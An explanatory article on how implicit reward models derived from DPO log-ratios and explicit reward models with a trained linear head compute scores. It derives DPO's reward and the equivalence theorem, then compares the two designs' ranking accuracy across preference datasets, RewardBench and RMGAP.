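# Implicit and explicit reward models: how DPO log-ratio rewards and trained reward heads generalise

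## How the two kinds of reward model compute a score

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score. Developers of language models use these scores where no simple rule can check an answer, mostly to train a language model by reinforcement learning, but also to pick the best of several sampled answers or to filter training data. They usually build the reward model from a language model too, and train it on pairs of responses in which someone has judged one to be better.

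An explicit reward model adds a linear head to a language model, which turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into a single score. An implicit reward model scores a response by how likely it is under a preference-trained language model relative to a fixed reference model (usually the same model before that training), so it needs no extra output. The implicit design comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell et al., 2023), which introduced the training method of the same name, known as DPO.

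In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss, so that only the formula for the score differed. The models still ranked unseen responses differently. This is puzzling, because the implicit formula has been proved to lose no generality. The proof and the experiments are compatible, and the explanation lies in what each formula computes and exactly what was proved.

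### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. In the standard set-up, a pair shows which response was preferred but not by how much, so training needs a rule that links scores to choices.

The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, every item $i$ has a hidden positive strength $p_i$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If we write each strength as $e^{r_i}$, where the score $r_i$ can be any real number, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$, the probability turns out to depend on the two scores only through their difference:

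$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic (sigmoid) function $\sigma$ turns a score difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 into about 0.73 and a difference of 2 into about 0.88.

The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative log of the probability that this rule assigns to the judgement on record, averaged over the training pairs:

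$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \text{average of } -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

When the two responses in a pair have equal scores, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls to about 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher, and rises to about 2.13 if it scores that response 2 points lower. So most of the training signal comes from pairs in the wrong order, and a pair already in the right order by a wide margin contributes almost nothing.

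The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so adding a constant to all scores for that prompt doesn't change any predicted preference, and the constant can differ between prompts. The preference pairs therefore can't be used to tell whether a score of 1.2 on one prompt is better than a score of 0.8 on another. The derivation of the implicit reward relies on this ability to shift scores separately for each prompt.

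The Bradley–Terry rule is a fairly strong assumption about how people choose. For instance, it cannot represent a circle of preferences, in which most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert treats it as a useful approximation that often works well. Explicit and implicit reward models share its faults equally, so those faults can't by themselves explain a difference between the two. The loss accepts any function $r$ that maps a prompt and a response to a number, and the two designs differ only in that function.

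### The explicit score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its backbone, a large neural network, takes in a sequence of tokens and produces a vector $h$ of $D$ numbers, called the hidden representation of that sequence. The unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, then turns $h$ into one number (a logit) per token, and softmax normalises the logits into probabilities for the next token.

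An explicit reward model keeps the backbone and replaces the unembedding matrix with a single vector $u$ of $D$ numbers, the linear head. The score is the inner product of the two vectors:

$$r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle,$$

that is, multiply each entry of $h_{x,y}$ by the corresponding entry of $u$ and add up the results. Here $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation of the prompt and the whole response together. In the implementation that Lambert gives, this is the vector at the last real token of the sequence (the padding that fills out a batch doesn't count). The position matters because these networks read from left to right, and only the vector at the end can draw on everything that came before it.

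Training adjusts the head and, normally, the backbone too. The vector $u$ defines a direction in the space of hidden representations, and a response scores higher the further its representation lies along that direction. The words of the response affect the score only through $h$, so two responses with no words in common get nearly the same score if the backbone maps them to nearly the same vector. The head can also give a very high score to a response that the original language model would almost never have produced.

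### Deriving the log-ratio reward

The implicit score looks less natural at first, and the reason for its form lies in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In standard RLHF, developers first train a reward model on preference pairs and then tune a language model to produce responses that score well. In that second stage the language model goes by the name of policy, the term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. If the policy could chase the score without limit, it would drift towards odd text that happens to exploit the reward model's errors, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

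$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The policy $\pi$ assigns probability $\pi(y|x)$ to the response $y$ given the prompt $x$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the average of $\ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The positive number $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

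**Finding the optimum.** Both parts of the objective are averages over responses from $\pi$, so they combine into one average of $r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$. Maximising this is the same as minimising the average of

$$\ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y).$$

Now define, for each prompt, a normalising constant and a new probability distribution:

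$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one. With these definitions, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \ln Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is never negative and is zero only if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, in closed form. It multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results.

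The formula is exact but of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response and cannot be computed in practice. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by sampling responses and gradually updating the policy.

**Solving for the reward.** The step that makes DPO possible is to read the same formula in the other direction. Take logarithms of both sides and solve for $r$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

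The reward is a function of its optimal policy, plus a term that is intractable to compute but depends only on the prompt.

**Cancelling the constant.** Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry rule. Both responses in the pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta \ln Z(x)$ appears once in each score and vanishes from the difference:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right).$$

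Everything left in the formula is computable. DPO puts a trainable language model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on the result. The score of a single response is then the log-ratio reward,

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The derivation found the optimal policy for a given reward. DPO reverses this by starting from a policy and finding the reward for which that policy is optimal. For any language model $\pi_\theta$, this reward is its log-ratio against the reference (substituting it into the formula for $Z(x)$ gives exactly 1). Fitting $\pi_\theta$ to preference pairs therefore amounts to fitting a reward model, and no second stage of training is needed because $\pi_\theta$ is already the optimal policy for that reward model. The DPO paper states this in its subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly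 a Reward Model", but Lambert remarks that people often miss it and think DPO only trains a policy.

A language model produces a response one token at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The log-ratio reward is therefore a sum over tokens. Each token contributes $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between its probability under the tuned model and its probability under the reference model, given the text so far. One token that gains 3 units of log-probability relative to the reference model adds as much reward as thirty tokens that gain 0.1 each. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives DPO in this token-by-token setting and arrives at the same loss, with a term for the value of the prompt cancelling just as $Z(x)$ does above.

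The explicit score uses one vector, at the end of the response, and a head of $D$ numbers. The log-ratio reward uses the hidden representation at every position before a token of the response. It passes each representation through the unembedding matrix to get the probability of the token that comes next, so the reward depends directly on the identity of each token.

### One pair, with numbers

Suppose that after some DPO training with $\beta = 0.1$, the default value in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the two responses in a pair have these log-probabilities:

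| Response | Tuned model | Reference model | Log-ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −45 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Rejected | −40 | −39 | −1 | −0.1 |

The chosen response's reward is higher by 0.4, so the implicit reward model ranks the pair correctly. The predicted probability that a judge would prefer the chosen response is $\sigma(0.4)$, or about 60%.

Yet under the tuned model, the rejected response still has a log-probability higher by 2, which makes it about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the chosen one. Under the reference model it was about 400 times as likely ($e^6$). Training closed most of that gap without reversing it, and the reward depends only on the change. Ranking the two responses by the tuned model's log-probability alone, without the reference, would wrongly put the rejected one first.

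At the start of training, the tuned model and the reference model are usually identical, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair is tied, with a loss of 0.69. In the example, the two log-ratios differ by 4 and the loss has fallen to about 0.51. They would have to differ by about 22 for the model to predict the preference with 90% confidence at $\beta = 0.1$.

Once both models are fixed, the coefficient $\beta$ does not affect the order of two responses. With $\beta = 0.5$, the rewards in the table would be 1.5 and −0.5 and the predicted preference would rise to about 0.88, but the chosen response would still rank first because the log-ratios would be the same. $\beta$ does affect training, because it determines how far the log-ratios have to move before the loss on a pair becomes small.

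### What the equivalence claim says

The derivation shows that every language model defines a reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* also contains a proof in the other direction. This proof is the source of the idea that explicit and implicit reward models are "the same", though what it establishes is narrower than that.

Call two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, so that $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$ for some function $f$. Equivalent reward functions predict the same Bradley–Terry preferences, because $f(x)$ cancels. They also have the same optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective. The theorem then runs as follows. Suppose that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero and that $\beta > 0$. Then for every reward function there is an equivalent one of the form

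$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

for some model $\pi$, and within each family of equivalent reward functions there is exactly one of this form. The proof constructs it: subtract $\beta \ln Z(x)$ from the original reward, and the remainder is the log-ratio reward of the optimal policy $\pi^*$.

An example with only two possible responses shows this. Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 0.8 and response B a probability of 0.2, an explicit reward model scores them 0 and 1, and $\beta = 1$. Then $Z = 0.8 \cdot e^0 + 0.2 \cdot e^1 \approx 1.34$, and the optimal policy gives A a probability of about 0.595 and B about 0.405. The log-ratio rewards are $\ln(0.595/0.8) \approx -0.295$ for A and $\ln(0.405/0.2) \approx 0.705$ for B. Both are lower than the explicit scores by $\ln Z \approx 0.295$, but the difference between them is still exactly 1, so the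 implicit and explicit scores rank the responses the same way and imply the same confidence in that ranking.

The example also shows a constraint that applies to log-ratio rewards but not to explicit scores. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt must add up to one, so the tuned model can make some responses more likely only by making others less likely, and the log-ratio rewards cannot all be positive. An explicit head can give every response a high score. By the theorem, this difference does not limit how the implicit model can rank responses, because adding the same amount to every response's score leaves their order unchanged.

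In principle, an implicit reward model can rank responses in any way that an explicit one can. One limit on this claim is that the proof lets the model $\pi$ be any probability distribution over responses, while a language model of a given size can represent only some of them. A later section discusses how much this restriction matters.

The other limit would remain even if models were unrestricted. The theorem proves that a suitable log-ratio reward exists, but not that training will find it. With unlimited data for every possible comparison, minimising the loss would lead both designs to the same preference probabilities. But real datasets cover a tiny share of the possible responses, and many reward functions fit the pairs in a dataset equally well while scoring other responses differently. Which of these functions training reaches depends on how the score is computed from the parameters.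 An update that corrects the order of one pair also shifts the scores of many other responses, and it shifts them differently when the score is $\langle u, h\rangle$ than when it is a sum of token log-ratios. The equivalence theorem doesn't cover this effect, so it neither predicts nor rules out a difference between the designs on unseen responses, which has to be tested empirically.

### Ranking accuracy and the three tests

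Answering it requires a measure. The standard one is ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A model that gives every response the same score has an accuracy of 0.5, as does, on average, a model that guesses. An implicit reward model starts at exactly 0.5 if its reference is the model it starts from, since all its scores are then zero. The pair in the table above counts as a full success, and would still do so if the rewards were 30 and −10, because accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the difference. This makes it suitable for comparing models whose scores are on different scales. Accuracy also treats the recorded preference as correct, so a model that judged quality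 better than the annotators would lose points on the pairs they got wrong.

The accuracy that matters here is accuracy on pairs that were not in the training data, and such pairs can differ from the training pairs in more than one way. The comparison by Razin and colleagues uses three tests:

- **In-distribution.** The test pairs come from the same source of prompts and responses as the training pairs. For reward models trained on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset of general chat, these are the pairs in the dataset's own test set.
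- **Token-level shift.** The responses keep their meaning but use different words. Razin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase all the responses in the UltraFeedback test set, and in two further versions translate them into French or Spanish. A reward model that responded to meaning alone would score about as well here as on the original test set.
- **Domain shift.** The test pairs come from another kind of task. After training on chat, the reward models had to rank solutions to mathematics and programming problems, from two collections of test pairs for reward models, RewardBench and RewardMATH.

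Whether a dataset counts as a token-level shift or a domain shift depends on the training data. In a second set of experiments, the same group trained on RewardMATH. The mathematics part of RewardBench then counted as the token-level shift, and the chat data, which had been closest to the training data in the earlier experiments, counted as domain shift along with the code.

The boundaries between the tests are matters of judgement. Paraphrasing best isolates a token-level shift, since the prompt and language stay fixed, as does the content if GPT-4.1 paraphrased accurately. Translation changes nearly every token, but a small language model may also represent French less well than English, which would lower accuracy for a reason that has little to do with word choice. Two mathematics benchmarks will differ in their problems as well as in how their solutions are phrased. Even the in-distribution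 test involves some change of wording. Razin and colleagues think it resembles a token-level shift more than a domain shift, because the test responses are similar to the training responses in meaning and structure but less so in their exact tokens.

### Better rankings and better policies

People often confuse the question of which reward model ranks responses better with the question of whether DPO or RLHF produces the better language model. To compare the reward models, researchers give both the same unseen pairs of responses and count how many each ranks correctly, so no model has to generate text. Comparing DPO with RLHF requires two finished language models to write responses, which somebody then judges.

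The language model inside an implicit reward model is also the final policy that DPO produces. In RLHF, the final policy is a separate language model, which reinforcement learning has optimised against the scores of an explicit reward model. The two policies therefore differ both in the kind of reward model behind them and in how they learned. During reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating new responses for the reward model to score, whereas DPO in its basic form uses only the responses already in the dataset. If one policy is better, the cause could be the reward model, the new responses or both.

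The original evidence for DPO concerned policies. *Direct Preference Optimization* used the language model GPT-4 to compare machine summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summary better in about 61% of cases, against about 57% for a model trained with PPO, then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. These figures don't directly measure how accurately either reward model ranks pairs. The paper's first results also suggested that DPO policies handle unfamiliar inputs about as well as PPO policies do, but it called for more thorough study of generalisation.

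In practice, developers can use an implicit reward model only to score responses, not to generate them. They can also use an explicit reward model to label the preference pairs for a DPO run. Findings about how the models rank responses are relevant to both uses, regardless of which method produces the better policy.

The same model can rank two responses differently as a reward model and as a policy. For the pair in the table, the tuned model gives the chosen response a higher reward but is still about seven times as likely to write the rejected one.

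## Accuracy across preference datasets and benchmarks

Several groups have compared implicit and explicit reward models on existing preference data. Some trained both kinds under matched conditions, while others evaluated released models and ranked them on a leaderboard. Explicit reward models are usually more accurate in both types of comparison. The gap is about three points in the largest matched experiment but over fifteen on parts of one leaderboard, and most of the extra gap on the leaderboard probably has little to do with the formula for the score.

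### Summarisation with the data order held fixed

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce an early OpenAI project that used human preferences to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. The task is known as TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), after the label Reddit users put on their own summaries. They trained both kinds of reward model at three sizes of the Pythia language model (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), with four random seeds each.

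Every reward model started from a language model already trained on human examples to write summaries, and this model also served as the reference for DPO. The explicit and implicit reward models then made one pass over the same 92,858 preference pairs, in the same order, with the same batch size and learning rate (which controls how far each update moves the parameters). DPO's additional setting, β, was 0.05.

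The explicit models ranked 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of the validation pairs correctly, from the smallest size to the largest. The implicit models were less accurate at every size, and this held across the four seeds.

These validation pairs are somewhat out-of-distribution. The training pairs compare summaries from 47 combinations of sources, such as different versions of a summarising model, and the validation pairs from 241. Many of the validation summaries therefore came from sources absent from the training data, and Huang and colleagues treat the set as a test of generalisation. The result also depends on the mix of pairs, since the smallest explicit model ranked 51% of pairs correctly in one batch of annotations and 77% in another.

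They suspected three causes, none of which they tested. The explicit loss acts only on the score at the end-of-text token, while DPO's loss acts on every token of the response. DPO's loss also contains β, which the explicit loss lacks. Finally, the log-ratio may be harder to change, because a linear head can easily learn a large change in score, whereas DPO has to shift the log-probabilities of many tokens to do the same.

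If the implicit model learns more slowly, the experiment puts it at a disadvantage by training both models for a single pass at the same learning rate. Better-chosen settings might remove that disadvantage.

### Three training sets, five unfamiliar test sets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tuned the explicit and implicit (DPO) reward models separately. Using the Gemma models and UltraFeedback, they tried several learning rates and numbers of epochs for each, and several values of β for DPO, then kept the settings with the highest in-distribution accuracy. These were one epoch at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ for the explicit model, and two epochs at 1×10⁻⁶ with β = 0.03 for DPO.

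In the search with Gemma-7B, the implicit model's accuracy ranged from 78.1% to 80.5%. The lowest figure came from training with the best learning rate and β but for one pass instead of two. At a learning rate five times as high, the second pass made almost no difference (80.0% against 80.2%). Badly chosen training settings can therefore lower an implicit model's accuracy by a couple of points, which could explain some of the gap that Huang and colleagues found.

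The main experiment used three language models that had already learned to follow instructions: Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from each of them on three datasets in turn:

- **UltraFeedback**, about 340,000 pairs, where GPT-4 judged the responses.
- **HH-RLHF**, about 115,000 pairs from conversations between people and Anthropic's model Claude, with human judgements.
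- **Arena**, about 22,000 pairs from the website Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two models.

Each reward model then ranked held-out pairs from its own dataset and pairs from five others: the two training sets it had not seen, a chat dataset called Nectar, a question-answering dataset called WebGPT, and OpenAI's summarisation data. The table gives ranking accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds. The out-of-distribution figures are also averaged over those five datasets.

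| Base model | Training set | In-distribution: implicit | In-distribution: explicit | Out-of-distribution: implicit | Out-of-distribution: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
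| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

In-distribution, the explicit and implicit models were about equally accurate. The explicit model won 52% of the runs, and the average accuracies over the nine rows differed by less than 0.1 points. Some individual rows showed larger gaps. The explicit model was 2.7 points ahead with Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, and the implicit model was 3.6 points ahead with Gemma-7B on HH-RLHF.

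Out of distribution, the explicit model was more accurate in every row of the table and won over 90% of the runs. Lin and colleagues report an average gap of 3 points and a maximum of 7. (The largest gap in the table is 4.9, so the 7 must come from a finer breakdown.) The gap is consistent but modest compared with the drop in accuracy caused by the shift itself. On unfamiliar data, average accuracy fell from about 77% to 66% for the explicit models and from 77% to 63% for the implicit models.

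The gap was widest for Gemma-2B, at 3.7 points on average, and narrowest for Gemma-7B, at 1.4. Size alone may not explain the difference, since Mistral-7B is about as large as Gemma-7B but had a gap of 3.2. The explicit model's 1-point lead when Gemma-7B trained on Arena is weak evidence, because that model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.1 points across seeds.

The Gemma-2B results for individual test sets are less one-sided, with the explicit model winning 11 of the 15 out-of-distribution comparisons. After training on Arena, the implicit model was about a point better on UltraFeedback and Nectar, and after training on HH-RLHF it was slightly better on the summarisation data. The figure of over 90% presumably counts each run's average over the five test sets, which smooths out such exceptions. The explicit model's largest wins were by nearly 5 points, after training on HH-RLHF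 and testing on Nectar or Arena, and after training on UltraFeedback and testing on WebGPT.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the implicit model suffers most when the shift is large. The examples they chose fit this, since HH-RLHF differs from Nectar in both prompts and responses, whereas Arena and Nectar both contain chats with recent models. But they did not measure the size of any shift, and other cases fit less well. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit model trailed by more than 4 points on Nectar, even though the two datasets share several sources of prompts.

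### New prompts and new responses separately

Moving from one preference dataset to another changes the prompts, the models that wrote the responses and often the judges. An average over five datasets can't show which of these changes hurts the implicit model, so Lin and colleagues ran two narrower tests with Gemma-2B.

For a prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The same group of people had judged the pairs in both datasets. For a response shift, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on the prompts from its validation set, but with new responses from two versions of Llama 3 8B, one of which had gone through further preference training. GPT-4 then judged the new pairs, following the procedure used to build UltraFeedback.

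The implicit model was less accurate than the explicit one in both tests, so a change in either the prompts or the responses is enough to cause a gap in accuracy. The paper plots these results without giving the numbers in the text and tests only one base model, so we can't tell from them which change does more harm.

The response shift is a weaker test of sensitivity to wording than Razin and colleagues' paraphrases, which keep the content of each response. Responses from a new model also differ in their claims, quality and length, and the two in a pair may be closer in quality than those in the training data. A reward model could therefore fail on them without being sensitive to wording.

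### Public DPO models on RewardBench

The best-known benchmark for reward models comes from Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*. They assembled prompts that each have one chosen and one rejected response, and tried to make the better response better for a reason that one can check, such as a bug or a factual error in the other. Four sections make up the new data:

- **Chat** has 358 fairly easy comparisons between chatbot answers.
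- **Chat Hard** has 456 comparisons that include trick cases, for instance a fluent answer to a slightly different question.
- **Safety** has 740 pairs, and tests whether a reward model prefers refusals to dangerous requests without also preferring them for harmless ones.
- **Reasoning** has 1,431 pairs, in which correct code or mathematics competes with a flawed version.

A fifth section, Prior Sets, contains test data from older preference datasets and has half the weight of each other section in the overall score.

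A DPO model can be evaluated as a reward model without extra training. Lambert and colleagues ranked the two responses in each pair by their log-ratios. By 2024 developers had published more DPO models than trained classifiers (the usual leaderboard name for explicit reward models), so this method made many chat models available for comparison.

Among open models, the highest-scoring DPO model was StableLM 2 12B Chat, at 77.4. Seven models scored higher, all trained as classifiers of some kind, and the best, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, reached 89.0. Part of the difference came from Prior Sets, where the DPO models in the top twenty scored between 48 and 56, close to chance, while the trained classifiers scored between 71 and 75. Averaging only the other four sections raises StableLM 2's score to 81.0 and moves it from eighth place to sixth.

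The matched experiment suggests that a gap of 15 points or more on Prior Sets is not strong evidence against the log-ratio reward. Two of the four sources in Prior Sets are Anthropic's helpfulness data, which belongs to HH-RLHF, and OpenAI's summarisation data. Lin and colleagues used both as test sets. When Gemma-2B was trained on UltraFeedback, the implicit model scored 56.8 on HH-RLHF and the explicit model 58.0. On summarisation, the scores were 60.6 and 62.5. With the same base model and training data, the gap shrinks to one or two points, and the explicit model also scores far below the public classifiers.

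So something other than the reward's form must produce most of the gap on Prior Sets. One possible cause is overlap in the training data, since Lambert and colleagues note that some classifiers that did well on this section had been trained on the corresponding training sets. But the Starling models had not, and Starling-RM-34B still scored 71.4, so direct overlap is not the whole explanation.

DPO models also did well on some tests. On Chat Hard, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 70.2, well above Starling-RM-34B at 57.2 and behind only ArmoRM at 76.8 among the models singled out. On the subset where the rejected response answers a similar but different prompt, it scored 83.6, against 67.9 for ArmoRM and 31.3 for Starling-RM-34B. Starling-RM-34B's score is far below chance, so it usually scored the answer to the wrong prompt higher.

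### Scoring without the reference model

Developers don't always document which reference model they used, so Lambert and colleagues tested ranking the two responses by their log-probability under the tuned model alone.

All 14 DPO models with reported results for this comparison became less accurate when scored without the reference model, by between 4.5 and 18 points. One possible cause is that a tuned model can still assign the rejected response a higher probability, as in the earlier worked example. Length is another problem, because every token has a negative log-probability and, without a reference model to offset it, each extra token lowers a response's score.

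Removing the reference model affected some sections much more than others. Without it, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct lost 35 points on Safety and 28 on Chat Hard but under 2 on Reasoning, where most of the models did slightly better. A plausible reason is that the correct and faulty versions in the Reasoning section's code pairs often differ in only one or two tokens. Their lengths and most of their text are therefore the same, so much of what the reference model would correct for cancels out when the two are compared.

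Three Qwen chat models were an exception in another way, gaining between 25 and 36 points on Chat when the reference model was removed. With the reference model, the 7B version had scored only 53.6 on Chat, where most DPO models scored above 90. Qwen's documentation does not make clear which reference model the developers used, so one possible explanation is that the benchmark used the wrong one.

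When Lambert and colleagues deliberately gave implicit reward models the wrong reference, a similar but different base model, the models' accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. This happens because the log-ratio, which should isolate what preference training changed, then also includes every other difference between the two models. Those differences can easily be larger than the effect of preference training. An explicit reward model doesn't use a reference model, so poor documentation of the reference model lowers only the implicit models' scores.

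### The same benchmark with matched training

Lin and colleagues also ran their Gemma-2B reward models on RewardBench, which separates the effect of the benchmark's content from the effect of which models developers happen to have published. The averages below cover the four new sections.

| Training set | Reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Implicit | 95.8 | 37.5 | 33.3 | 73.6 | 60.1 |
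| Arena | Explicit | 89.6 | 35.9 | 37.7 | 62.0 | 56.3 |
| HH-RLHF | Implicit | 65.6 | 47.7 | 68.2 | 65.0 | 61.6 |
| HH-RLHF | Explicit | 89.3 | 40.4 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 68.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Implicit | 93.8 | 39.1 | 50.5 | 71.7 | 63.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Explicit | 95.8 | 46.6 | 52.4 | 83.0 | 69.4 |

On RewardBench, the explicit model scored 6 to 7 points higher after training on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, but the implicit model scored almost 4 points higher after training on Arena. This surprised Lin and colleagues, who conjectured that it happened because two of RewardBench's sections consist of chat, as Arena does. The section scores only partly support this. The implicit model led by 6 points on Chat and under 2 on Chat Hard, but by nearly 12 on Reasoning, which accounts for most of its overall lead. None of the three training sets focuses on reasoning, and Lin and colleagues leave the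 question open.

All six models scored below 50 on Chat Hard, so at this size both implicit and explicit reward models tended to prefer the trick answer. When two models both fail, a difference of a few points between them is weak evidence of which is the better judge.

### Matching the style a prompt asks for

In most benchmarks one response is simply better, but in the more recent *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) the best response depends on what the user wants. Each item contains four responses to the same task in different styles, and each response has a prompt that makes it the right choice. In one item, the responses explain what armed robbery is. The prompt for a terse, formal response comes from somebody preparing legal documents, and the prompt for a long, chatty one comes from somebody planning a safety workshop for teenagers.

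There are 1,097 such items. Each response is the right answer to one prompt and a wrong answer to the other three. A reward model that ranks the four styles in the same order for every prompt therefore gets exactly half of the pairs right and picks the best of the four exactly a quarter of the time. A model can exceed these levels only if its rankings depend on the prompt.

Zhou and Li scored two public DPO models by their log-ratios, alongside trained classifiers and language models prompted to act as judges. The table leaves out the judges.

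| Model | Reward | Pairs ranked correctly (%) | Best of four chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Explicit | 68.0 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Explicit | 61.9 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4 | 31.1 |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | Implicit | 54.5 | 29.9 |
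| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 50.0 | 25.2 |

The two Tülu 3 models are the most informative pair, because both are built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The explicit one ranked 7.3 points more of the pairs correctly, and it was ahead in all four of the benchmark's domains, by between 5 points on reasoning tasks and 9 on safety. Zhou and Li report that its rankings also changed less often when they rephrased the prompt. (They rephrased prompts and left the responses alone, so this is not a token-level shift in the sense used here.)

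In a test of style, the implicit models scored only about 5 points above what a fixed order of styles would achieve, so the prompts had little effect on how they ranked the responses. This may be surprising, since the log-ratio depends directly on which words a response uses. Two models are not enough to tell whether the result comes from the log-ratio or from the preferences in their training data. The items are also artificial. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and other language models did most of the checking.

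RewardBench and RMGAP rank RM-Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B-Beta in opposite orders, which is a reason for caution about rankings of this sort. On RewardBench, RM-Mistral-7B, a classifier, scored 79.3 and Zephyr-7B-Beta scored 71.8. On RMGAP, RM-Mistral-7B scored at chance, behind both DPO models. It may have a strong, fixed bias towards certain styles, or something may have gone wrong when it was run.

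### What else differs between two models on a leaderboard

Models on a leaderboard differ in more than the form of their reward, and these other differences are often large enough to produce a gap on their own. We therefore can't attribute a gap to the form of the reward from the leaderboard alone. Each row below compares two models that have the same form of reward but differ in some other way.

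| What changes | Form | Scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of the preference data (Zephyr-7B-alpha and beta) | Implicit | 73.4 and 71.8 | 1.6 |
| Size of the model (Tülu 2 DPO, 7B and 70B) | Implicit | 71.7 and 76.1 | 4.4 |
| Base model and earlier tuning (Zephyr on Mistral and on Gemma) | Implicit | 71.8 and 66.4 | 5.4 |
| Version of the training recipe (Skywork-Reward on Llama 3.1 8B) | Explicit | 73.1 and 84.1 | 11.0 |
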